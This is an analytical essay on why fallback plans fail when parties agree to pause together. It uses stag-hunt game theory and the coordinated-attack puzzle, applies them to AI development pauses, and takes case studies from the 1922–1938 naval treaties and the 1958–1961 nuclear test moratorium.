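# Why fallback plans fail when several parties agree to pause or withdraw

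## What a coordinated pause is and what its fallback plan has to do

In a coordinated pause, several parties stop or limit the same activity, each because the others do. Naval powers have stopped building battleships on these terms, and nuclear powers have stopped testing bombs. In a coordinated withdrawal, several parties remove forces or personnel on a shared schedule, as military coalition members do when they leave a country together. The idea has recently entered AI policy, where the parties would be frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) or the governments with authority over them.

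Agreements to pause or withdraw together often fail, and the parties usually know this when they sign. A fallback plan is what they decide in advance to do if the pause or withdrawal fails. The trigger is the event or finding that starts a pause, ends it or sets off the fallback plan. Many plans also depend on readiness, the ability to resume the paused activity quickly. A shipyard stays ready by keeping its skilled workers, and a test site by keeping its crews.

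Five kinds of fallback recur in the history of these agreements:

- A right to resume frees the parties to take up the activity again once one of them has broken the pause.
- An escape clause lets a party exceed the agreed limits in stated circumstances without leaving the agreement.
- A third-party guarantee commits an outsider, such as a great power or a peacekeeping force, to protect a party that the others let down.
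- An automatic penalty takes effect after a breach unless somebody makes a new decision to stop it.
- An evacuation plan gets people out of danger when a withdrawal goes wrong, though it does nothing to rescue the withdrawal.

A fallback plan changes how the parties behave while the pause holds, as well as protecting them if it fails. A party that will be safe if the others cheat has less reason to cheat first out of fear. But if a party can restart at a week's notice, it may also see more to gain from cheating. Simple game theory shows how these two effects compare.

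### The assurance game

In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, hunters will eat well if they all stay at their posts until the stag comes, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others lose the stag. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies the story to states that would all prefer to disarm together but are afraid of disarming alone. Game theorists call this situation the assurance game.

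Suppose two parties each decide whether to pause, and neither can see the other's choice. The table shows one party's payoffs. The numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured such payoffs for a real agreement.

| | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| This party pauses | 4 | 0 |
| This party continues | 3 | 2 |

The joint pause is the best result for both parties, so neither gains by cheating a partner who is certain to comply. But a party that pauses alone gets 0. If the other party complies with probability *p*, pausing brings 4*p* on average and continuing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better when *p* is above 2/3. That figure is the party's assurance threshold, the lowest probability of compliance by the others at which pausing is at least as good as continuing. A party that is only 60% sure of its partner will continue, even though it would much rather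 that both stopped, and its partner may be reasoning the same way.

A shorter calculation gives the same threshold. A party loses 2 (2 − 0) by pausing when the other does not, and gains 1 (4 − 3) by pausing when the other does. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 2/(2 + 1).

A fallback plan that raises the lone pauser's payoff from 0 to 1, perhaps because a guarantor covers part of the damage, shrinks the loss to 1 and lowers the threshold to 1/2. Jervis gives a real proposal with the same logic. White Rhodesians in the 1970s were willing to stay in the country if most of the others stayed, but in a mass exodus the last to leave would get the least for their property. He argued that a scheme guaranteeing fair payment to anyone who left would make white Rhodesians more likely to stay.

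Suppose instead that the fallback is readiness, and that the same readiness helps a party that breaks the pause first. The warm shipyard protects a navy whose rivals have cheated, but it also gives a head start to a navy that means to cheat. Say the lone pauser still gets 1, but the payoff from breaking first rises from 3 to 3.8. The gain from complying is now only 0.2, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.83. The parties would have been better off with no fallback. In this example, readiness does more harm than good once it raises the first breaker's payoff above 3.5. At 4, this is no longer an assurance game, because cheating yields the same payoff as complying even with a perfectly reliable partner.

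*The Stag Hunt*, a book on the game, repeats an old observation that cooperation is harder among many hunters than between two. Suppose there are five parties, a single refusal breaks the pause, and each party is 90% likely to comply, independently of the rest. The chance that the other four all comply is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. That is just under the 2/3 needed, so five fairly trustworthy parties do not pause. The same chance is well above the threshold with the first version of the fallback, so they do pause, but far below it with the second.

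| | Payoff from pausing alone | Payoff from breaking first | Assurance threshold | Reliability needed from each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 90.4% |
| Fallback protects the lone pauser | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 84.1% |
| The same readiness also helps the first breaker | 1 | 3.8 | 0.83 | 95.5% |

The five-party figure assumes that the pause needs every party and that each decides independently, but neither assumption may hold. Some pauses can survive one absentee, and parties watch each other, so their decisions are hardly independent. If they all tend to comply or defect together, the chance that the other four comply could be as high as 0.9. Suspicion can also spread and make each party less reliable. In Jervis's account, a hunter who voices his suspicions makes the others more likely to desert.

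### Readiness, and the threat to resume

Jervis concluded from the same reasoning that a state is best placed when it suffers little if others cheat but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation collapses. A fallback plan that makes everyone comfortable after a breakdown undermines the second condition. It raises the payoff from mutual continuation, which pushes the threshold back up. In the example, if the protective fallback also lifts that payoff from 2 to 2.5, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

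Research on deterrence has found that weapons can similarly help or harm peace. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) compares a model in which both sides have complete information with one in which each is unsure what the other will do. Weapons always deter in the first model, but in the second, larger stocks can help peace over one range and damage it over another. The paper also finds that expecting a peacekeeping intervention may improve the incentives for peace. This gives some support to third-party guarantees, which can protect the victim of a breach without further arming a party that may later cheat.

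Whether the parties are in an assurance game depends partly on how much danger they share. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that choose their speed of development from moment to moment and can pause or resume at any time. Once the leading firm's capability passes a slowly rising safety threshold, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Of the two patterns, racing and restraint, only racing can sustain itself when that risk is low, and only restraint can when it is high. In between, both can, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, much as in the stag hunt.

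The fallback in this model is the freedom to resume, and the prospect of a future race can deter both firms from cheating now. Secrecy weakens this deterrent because, when progress stays hidden until deployment, a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts from a harsher game. Two countries pause frontier AI, and each gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances undetected, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating beats complying however reliable the partner is, so trust alone cannot sustain the pause. The pause holds only because inspectors may find a secret advance in time for the other country to restart, which cuts the cheat's payoff to 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough, because the expected payoff from cheating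 is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, just under the 2.5 from complying.

The threat to resume works only if the injured country would carry it out. Here it would, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. If those payoffs were reversed, the agreement would still include the right to resume, but both sides would know the country wouldn't use it. Similarly, promises from guarantors, or from anyone who has agreed to impose a penalty, work only if they would find it worth following through when the time came.

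The parties must also be able to restart quickly. In Gan's example, the stock of computer chips keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat could catch up with the frozen leader in 12 months at the start but in under 6 by month 24. The less time the parties have to respond, the more inspection they need, and at month 18.9 its cost exceeds what the pause is worth to them. That point comes at month 14.8 if a restart takes one month to organise, and at month 10.9 if it takes two. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but it is plausible that slower restarts shorten a pause. The chips that would make a restart faster are also the ones a cheat would use.

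A fallback plan has to help a party that is left pausing alone, while doing as little as possible to reward whoever breaks the pause first or to make a general breakdown more tolerable. Someone must also be willing to carry it out in time for it to matter.

### Why messages may not be enough

So far we have taken the probability that the others will comply as given. In practice, a party has to estimate it, largely from what the others tell it. Computer scientists found a limit to what such communication can achieve when they studied a puzzle called the coordinated attack problem.

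Two divisions of an army camp on hilltops on either side of a valley that the enemy holds. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes a night when every message arrives. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and General B receives it. A will not attack without knowing that B received the message, so B sends an acknowledgement. A receives it, but B does not know that, and B knows that A will not attack without it. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A does not know whether B received that message, and the exchange continues in this way until dawn.

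No number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack, which can be proved by induction on the number of messages delivered. If none is delivered, B has heard of no plan, so there can be no joint attack. Now suppose that *k* messages are too few but *k* + 1 are enough. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack together or not at all, the receiver has to attack even if it never arrived. But then *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that they were too few.

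The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels of knowledge. Disloyalty does not cause the problem. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* describes the generals as a single team with identical interests, playing against an environment that controls the messages.

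Parties that sign a pause together at a treaty ceremony avoid the problem because they have common knowledge of its terms. Halpern and Moses point out that people can gain common knowledge by being present together when something happens, such as a handshake on a deal. The problem arises later, when one party sees evidence that a trigger has been met and the others are far away.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) studies a situation of this kind, in which only one of two players learns which game they are playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* calls the players Lizzi and Joanna and gives the ordinary state of the world a probability of 0.51 and the other state 0.49. In our pause example, the second state is a danger that makes a joint pause worthwhile, with the payoffs in the first table above. In the ordinary state, each player does best by carrying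 on, whatever the other does. Only Lizzi can see which state holds. If there is danger, her computer sends Joanna a message, Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until the network drops a message. We assume that it drops one in ten.

1. If Lizzi sees no danger, her computer sends nothing and she carries on.
2. If Joanna receives nothing, either there is no danger (0.51) or there is danger and the message went astray (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). The first is about ten times as likely, so she carries on.
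3. Suppose Lizzi sees danger and her computer receives no confirmation. Either the network dropped her message, or it delivered the message and dropped the reply. The odds are 0.1 to 0.09, or about 53% to 47%. In the first case Joanna is in the position of step 2 and carries on. So the chance that Joanna pauses is at most 47%, well under Lizzi's threshold of 2/3, and Lizzi carries on.
4. Suppose Joanna did receive the message, and her computer confirmed it but got nothing back. She faces the same odds about Lizzi, who carries on in the more likely case. Joanna carries on too.

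The same argument applies at every later step, so neither party pauses even when the danger is real, both know it, and each knows that the other knows it. According to *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, the result also holds when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once, as in much diplomacy.

The usual reply is that real parties do not wait for certainty. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, write that common knowledge is necessary for *perfect* coordination. Few governments or companies expect that. Suppose the messenger gets through 95% of the time, and the generals have agreed beforehand that A attacks after sending one message and B attacks after receiving it. They will then attack together 95% of the time, far above a threshold of 2/3. Morris and Shin also review common *p*-belief, a weaker notion that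 game theorists use for such cases. It roughly replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*" at every level of the tower. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, shows that different ways of making this substitution lead to very different notions.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Somebody has to know the 95%, and *A computer scientist looks at game theory* cautions that this probability is often hard to determine in the situations the puzzle represents. The electronic mail game also shows that a decent channel does not help parties who keep waiting for one more confirmation, because a missing confirmation is itself bad news. They would probably do better to agree in advance on what each must do after a single signal or on a set date.

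A good fallback helps here too. The chain of reasoning holds only if the threshold is above 47%, and the protective fallback in the example leaves it at 50%, slightly too high to break the chain. If the fallback raised the lone pauser's payoff to 1.2 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 44%, and both parties could sensibly pause once the first message had arrived.

### Three routes to failure, and the choice of cases

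A pause or withdrawal can fail through refusal, poor communication or divergent interests. Refusal means that a party the others need stays out or walks out. That party may still prefer a joint pause to any other outcome but think the others are too unlikely to comply. Poor communication is the generals' problem, in which the parties are willing to act together but cannot establish in time that a trigger has been met or what the others will do about it. Interests diverge when at least one party no longer ranks mutual restraint first, or never did. This can happen over time even if every party started in good faith because, as Jervis notes, leaders cannot bind their successors.

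Real failures mix the three, and a refusal often has divergent interests behind it. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Protecting a party that pauses alone can resolve a refusal that comes from fear, and clear signals and fixed dates can resolve confusion. Neither helps much when a party has come to prefer the activity to the pause. Only a penalty that is large enough to change that party's payoffs, and that somebody is willing to impose, might work then. Each failure therefore raises the question of whether a better fallback would have changed the outcome or the parties' interests had already determined it.

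Each case had to involve several parties, a stated plan for failure, and a test of that plan. Five military and diplomatic cases meet these conditions, from the naval building holiday of 1922 to the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. The three cases from frontier AI fit more loosely because OpenAI and Anthropic paused separately in 2026, and the international agreements to limit AI are still drafts.

This rule selects for failures. A pause that holds never tests its fallback plan, and if the plan helped by reassuring the parties or deterring cheating, it may leave little evidence of having done so. The cases can show how fallback plans fail and sometimes why, but estimating how often they fail requires larger samples of agreements.

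## The naval building holiday and its escalator clauses, 1922–1938

In the winter of 1921–22 the five leading naval powers met in Washington and agreed to stop building battleships for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to give up most of the large battleships they had under construction. The pause, which became known as the naval holiday, lasted fifteen years, and the powers wrote several fallback plans for it, some better than others.

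*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in the State Department's series Foreign Relations of the United States, contains the treaty's text. The powers could not lay the keel of a new capital ship (roughly, a battleship or battlecruiser) for ten years from 12 November 1921. There were a few exceptions, such as two new ships for Britain and some replacements that France and Italy could start in 1927 and 1929. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches.

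The treaty also limited each power's eventual battleship tonnage: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan accepted 60% of the American figure. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, saw an advantage in this because the Americans would have to cut their fleet too. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to add bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

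Each power told the others the size of any new ship and the date it laid the keel, and no inspectors checked these reports.

If the treaty stopped suiting a party, that party could ask for a conference, and in wartime it could suspend most of its obligations. It could also end the treaty on 31 December 1936 or later by giving two years' notice. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five, so none would have to keep to the building pause alone, and all five had to meet within a year of the notice.

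Two years' notice was less useful than it sounds, because the treaty restricted building but not design. A navy that had decided to leave could spend the notice period designing ships far over the limit and start building them the day the treaty lapsed. Its former partners could do the same only if they were equally sure that they wanted such ships. The notice periods in draft AI agreements raise the same problem.

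### The escalator clause of 1930

The powers met again in London in 1930 and that April signed the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which NavWeaps reproduces. They agreed not to lay down replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, which extended the holiday to the earliest date the Washington treaty could end. France and Italy kept the right to build the replacements they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929.

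Smaller warships were harder to limit. The Washington treaty had limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and had left destroyers and submarines almost unrestricted. Part III of the London treaty set totals for all three types, but only for the United States, Britain and Japan. Italy wanted parity with France, France refused, and neither joined Part III.

This left Britain especially exposed, because it had capped its cruisers and destroyers while two naval powers close to home could build as many as they liked. In stag hunt terms, Britain risked becoming the lone pauser. Without some protection it might well have refused the caps, and the Americans and Japanese would then have had little reason to accept theirs.

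Article 21 let a party to Part III exceed its limits if it believed that new building by an outsider materially affected its security. It only had to tell the other two parties how much tonnage it meant to add, in which types of ship, and why. They could then make a proportionate increase. If Britain had answered a French programme by adding 15,000 tons of destroyers to its allowance of 150,000, a rise of 10%, the United States could have added 15,000 tons to its own 150,000, and Japan 10,550 to its 105,500. People called this an escalator clause because everyone's limits went up together.

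The escalator clause was a well-designed fallback. It protected the parties that had paused, and it gave none of the three a head start over the others, because it applied only to building by outsiders and let the other two keep pace. Its weakness was that each party judged for itself whether that building threatened its security, so only embarrassment stopped a party from claiming a threat that didn't exist.

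The clause did come into use, though without much drama. The US State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* lists months of correspondence in 1936 between Washington, London and Tokyo about keeping tonnage under Article 21 and a related provision. In December, with the treaty about to expire, Japan was preparing to invoke the article to keep some old submarines. American officials thanked the Japanese for settling the matter, and the State Department accepted in an informal statement that Japan had the right to be the sole judge of its needs. By then Japan had been withdrawing from the whole treaty system for two years.

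Article 21 didn't cover battleships. For those, the fallback was still the two years' notice.

### Japan leaves

The Japanese ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, delivered that notice on 29 December 1934. Hull (1934) pointed out the same day, in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, that the treaty would stay in force until the end of 1936, leaving two years to negotiate.

Japan's reasons for giving notice left little to negotiate about. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said that his government's basic policy was to abolish the ratios. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed, so it was acting alone. Hull replied that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal fleets. American diplomats did not claim that Japan was breaking the treaty. In one telegram to the US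 State Department that month, they described the notice as something Japan had "a legal right to do".

No escape clause could have satisfied Japan, because it objected to the agreed limits themselves. Article 21 helped countries that accepted the limits but feared others not bound by them.

The conference that the treaty required opened in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out on 15 January 1936. On 25 March the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan. In his *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation, told the Senate he regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the new treaty did not reduce total tonnage. The new treaty also did not renew the ban on new battleships, so the holiday would end on 31 December 1936. After that, the signatories would limit the type of ship they built but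 mostly not the number.

Under the terms in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a battleship could still displace no more than 35,000 tons, but the maximum gun calibre fell from 16 inches to 14. The gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to the lower one by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Nobody had to invoke the clause or prove anything, so silence from Japan would count as refusal.

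A separate provision, Article 25, covered countries outside the treaty that built ships over the limits, and required three months of consultation before a signatory could respond. The signatories also promised to send each other the particulars of every major warship at least four months before laying its keel, but Japan had left and did not have to share this information with them.

### The gun-calibre deadline

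A shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its diameter, so a 16-inch shell is about 50% heavier than a 14-inch shell of the same shape.

Britain had pressed for the smaller gun, mainly to save money. The naval historian Matthew Wright describes what followed in a 2018 article for Navy General Board. The first two ships of the King George V class, in the 1936 programme, had 14-inch guns as the treaty required. The Admiralty did not expect Japan to accept the limit and hoped to give the 1937 ships 16-inch guns. But a battleship's main guns and mountings took so long to make that Britain had to order them by late 1936, months before the deadline. Japanese diplomats would not say beforehand what their government would do, so Britain ordered 14-inch guns again, for three more ships of the same class.

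It then spent the early months of 1937 asking Japan to accept the limit. By January the United States, France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had all agreed to 14 inches, with an exception for two Soviet ships (Hull, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*). On 18 January British diplomats put the question formally in Tokyo. The Japanese opposed any limit on the type of ship without a limit on numbers but promised a definite answer in "a week or a little more" (Hull, 1937, *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*). More than two months passed before Japan declined on 27 March, as Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1937). A member asked whether he realised that the treaty's value was now "practically nil", and Eden said he would not assume that at all.

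On 1 April the limit rose to 16 inches, exactly as the treaty provided. For the five King George Vs it was too late.

The Americans were on a different schedule, and on 4 June they had still not chosen the guns for the two North Carolina-class battleships, on which work had already begun. The US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* shows them making a last appeal to the other Washington powers to keep to 14 inches and asking for replies before 21 June. The Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) carried a London report of 18 June that Japan had refused again. The United States then switched the two ships to 16-inch guns, late in their design.

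Japan laid down the battleship Yamato the same year, which displaced over 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. This broke no treaty, since Japan's obligations had ended on 31 December 1936.

| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the 14-inch limit | Proposed it | Accepted it if the others did | Refused it |
| When the navy had to settle the calibre | Late 1936 | After 4 June 1937 | No treaty deadline |
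| Right to fit 16-inch guns | From 1 April 1937 | From 1 April 1937 | No limit after 1936 |
| Guns on the ships in question | 14-inch | 16-inch | 18.1-inch |

A legal right to respond is useful only if it takes effect before the factory's deadline for orders. For Britain, it took effect at least three months too late, while the United States had at least two months to spare. Both had signed the same clause, so the difference came entirely from their production schedules.

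Britain could have bet on a Japanese refusal and ordered 16-inch guns anyway, but it would have been preparing to exceed a limit that it had proposed itself and was still urging on Japan. If Japan had accepted, the guns would have been useless for those ships. Britain could also have delayed the ships, but Germany and Italy were working on new battleships too. Japan lost nothing by keeping quiet and, whether or not it meant to, used up the time in which Britain could have responded.

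The building holiday may itself have slowed rearmament, because gunmakers who go many years with few orders are unlikely to keep their full capacity. Wright identifies the time needed to make heavy guns as the bottleneck in British rearmament. In April 1937, people in the Admiralty suggested avoiding this delay by building a ship around four gun mountings made in 1915–17 and stored since the 1920s. A longer holiday probably means slower rearmament afterwards, so the fallback would have to be triggered earlier.

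As the table shows, the country most committed to the limit ended up with the smallest guns, which is awkward for anyone designing an escalator clause. Gun calibre is only part of a battleship's strength, though, and a 14-inch ship was not necessarily a bad one.

### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

The change of April 1937 applied only to guns, though Wright notes that even authoritative histories sometimes claim it also raised the tonnage limit. The signatories needed Article 25 to raise tonnage, and it applied only if a country outside the treaty had actually authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits.

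Early in 1938, as Time reported, Britain, France and the United States heard that Japan was building battleships of 46,000 tons and asked whether this was true. On 12 February Japan refused to disclose its plans. In a reply quoted in a chronology on ibiblio, it said that information about individual ships would do nothing for fair disarmament without a limit on numbers. Japan was by then building Yamato, which was far larger than the rumoured 46,000 tons.

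The trigger had been met, but the three governments couldn't show it. Johnson reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that, at a meeting on 1 March, the French representative said his government had been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. A week later, Hull (1938) conceded in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence", although he wanted to escalate.

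Officials in Washington looked for a way round this. According to the *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*, the navy wanted to use Article 25 regardless. Norman Davis preferred Article 26, which required only that a change of circumstances had affected a party's security. But Article 26 was too weak to be of use, because it only let a party depart from its announced building programme for the current year. Only Article 25 would lift the limits on size for the rest of the treaty's life, and it required proof that Japanese secrecy made unobtainable.

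The United States invoked Article 25 at the end of March without the proof. Nobody could stop it, because after three months of consultation each party could depart from the limits even without the others' consent.

The consultation was a real negotiation, however. Hull at first wanted no upper limit on tonnage. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that at a meeting on 12 April the British argued that any reasonable ceiling, even a high one, was better than none, and the French feared that an open-ended American departure would set off building in Europe. Britain wanted a limit of about 40,000 tons, partly because its home yards could not dock a ship more than 110 feet wide. The Americans wanted at least 45,000.

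On 30 June the three signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the navy, admitted to the Commons that the tonnage was higher than Britain had wanted but was the lowest the three could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped the other European powers would too.

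Using the new right then took more time. Britain ordered the first two ships of its larger design, Lion and Temeraire, in February 1939 and laid them down that summer, well over a year after Japan had laid down Yamato. War began within months, and Britain never finished either ship.

### Did the clauses prolong restraint?

The escalator clauses arguably made it possible to have a treaty at all after Japan had left. Wright describes American naval planners as suspicious of Japan and unhappy with the 14-inch gun limit, and they would hardly have accepted it without such a clause. For more than a year after the gun limit lapsed, the signatories kept designing battleships within the 35,000-ton limit.

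The consultation rule also seems to have had some effect. The first American sketches for a faster battleship, in early 1938, came to just over 49,000 tons, but the United States built the resulting Iowa class to the 45,000-ton limit. Germany signed a similar protocol on the same day as the others, and Italy joined the three-power protocol that December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). Without the escalator clause, the parties would probably have abandoned the limit instead of raising it.

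On a less flattering reading, the clauses only recorded what the least restrained powers had already decided. Within fifteen months, the gun limit rose in response to Japan's refusal, and the tonnage limit rose to the figure the Americans had asked for. Wright argues that of the six powers working on new battleships in the mid-1930s, only Britain, France and the United States felt obliged to keep within the limits. If he is right, the German and Italian signatures are weak evidence of restraint. The escalation also gave Japan an excuse. According to a report reproduced in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Japanese naval circles claimed after the American decision that ships of over 35,000 tons would compel Japan to build bigger ones, but Japan had already started building Yamato the year before.

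The first reading fits the signatories' behaviour towards each other, and the second fits Japan's. The clauses kept battleship design moderate for perhaps two years among countries that mostly wanted moderation anyway, but they had no visible effect on Japan, whose building everyone feared. By December 1934 Japan preferred having no treaty limits to accepting any ratio it was likely to get. A better escape clause would not have changed that, and it is hard to see what penalty the others would have been willing to impose.

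An earlier deadline in the escalator clause could have spared Britain its disadvantage in guns. The powers signed the treaty in March 1936 and gave Japan a year to answer. A deadline of 1 October 1936 would have fallen before Britain had to place its orders, and Japan could not have delayed the outcome by staying silent, because silence counted as refusal.

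## The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty that set an end date and a notice period, as the naval powers had. Each government separately announced what it would do and on what conditions, and the pause lasted 34 months.

Fear of fallout, the radioactive debris of a nuclear explosion, had made testing unpopular almost everywhere. The three countries carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect a secret test. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force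 of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year once negotiations began on 31 October. The pause would hold "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union", as he recalled in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958). All three countries then hurried through a last round of tests. The Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November, three days after the talks opened. This broke Eisenhower's condition in the first week, but the United States kept to the pause anyway.

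### What each side promised about resuming

In August 1959, with little progress at the Geneva talks, the United States and Britain extended their suspension of testing to the end of the year. Time reported that the Soviet Union had announced it would not test until another country did.

On 29 December Eisenhower let the American promise lapse. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would not do so without announcing it in advance. This gave the Pentagon the freedom it wanted but did not authorize any tests. On 3 January 1960, by the Nuclear Weapon Archive's dating, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeated his pledge not to test unless the Western powers did.

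| Announced | By | Promise | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | United States | No tests for a year from the start of talks | A Soviet test |
| August 1959 | United States and Britain | No tests until 31 December 1959 | The date |
| August 1959 and January 1960 | Soviet Union | No tests | A test by somebody else (in the later version, by the West) |
| December 1959 | United States | To announce any resumption first | Nothing stated |

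The fallback was a right to resume testing, and each government decided for itself when it could do so. Eisenhower had promised notice without saying how much, so an announcement the evening before would have kept the promise. The declarations covered explosions but not preparations, such as the tunnels, cables and instruments that a test requires, just as the Washington treaty had restricted building but not design.

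### France, earthquakes and Berlin

France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. It had not joined the pause and would not accept a test ban separate from wider nuclear disarmament. Since France was a Western power, the Soviet Union could have claimed that its condition for resuming tests was met. But the Soviet Union did not test for another eighteen months, so the French test seems to have been more an excuse for resuming than a cause.

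The Geneva talks meanwhile stalled over underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. In January 1959 the Americans announced new data suggesting that the experts had been too optimistic. The Soviets called this a diversion, and John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, admitted privately that it would look to them like a breach of faith. The Soviets were right to challenge the numbers. Burr and Montford explain that US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and that the work was so secret that the error took years to come out.

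In theory, a country could also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. By one estimate, a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, which struck some officials as absurd. But nobody could refute the physics, and after a briefing in July 1959 Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests looked impossible.

By the spring of 1960 the two sides had nevertheless come close to a treaty banning all but small underground tests, which a further moratorium would cover. They left the length of that moratorium and the number of inspections to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed. In July the Soviets offered three inspections a year, while the West wanted twenty.

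Both sides knew that inspectors would learn about more than nuclear testing. Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". For him, verification was a military disadvantage even if he meant to comply.

In the summer of 1961, the Soviet Union threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western occupation rights in West Berlin. The United States responded with a military build-up, and in August the East Germans began to build the Berlin Wall.

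### Preparing without being seen to prepare

The United States had let much of its ability to test decay. From June 1960 until early 1961, the Nevada test site had no budget for readiness, only for Vela Uniform, a research programme on detecting underground explosions. In the spring of 1961, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, estimated that it would take about six months to resume testing and wanted to cut this to two. Its staff argued that a shorter lead time would make decisions about testing more urgent and stop officials from using the long lead time as an excuse for delay. The laboratory therefore wanted readiness partly because it would bring testing closer, which is what opponents of readiness feared.

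Much of this argument passed through General Austin Betts, director of military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission, which made and tested American nuclear weapons. On 2 May 1961 he refused a request from Livermore to begin construction and install cables and instruments in Nevada. The same day Kenneth Pitzer, who chaired the commission's main advisory committee, urged it to bring an underground test programme within a few days of firing. Betts replied that month that this would require major digging and a large rise in spending, and that any disclosure might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith. He thought less conspicuous work could cut the time needed to get ready for a test to a few weeks.

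In June Betts proposed to continue digging tunnels under cover of Vela Uniform. But Los Alamos, the other weapons laboratory, needed vertical holes, and he saw no way to drill them discreetly. In July John Foster, Livermore's new director, asked the commission to worry less about the public finding out. Betts refused on July 31 because Washington had, if anything, become more sensitive about publicity. A week later Foster asked whether they could at least buy the cable and leave it at the factory.

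An unsigned paper from that summer recommended the opposite approach. The president would announce that the country was preparing underground test sites and that their use would depend on events over the next few weeks. The author thought news of the preparations would probably get out anyway.

The open approach had one clear advantage: secret readiness cannot deter anyone, and if the other side discovers it, it looks like a plan to cheat. But the draft announcement also declared that the Soviets might already be testing, and during the Berlin crisis Moscow could easily have concluded from it that the Americans had decided to resume testing.

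Moscow would not have been far wrong to suspect that the United States was preparing to test. At the end of July a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reported that there was no urgent need to test, and President Kennedy ordered preparations for tests that would start no earlier than 1962. In early August he told the National Security Council, "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon", though he worried about the reaction at the United Nations. On 8 August his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan, according to the document list in the State Department's *August 1961*.

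### The Soviet series and the American reply

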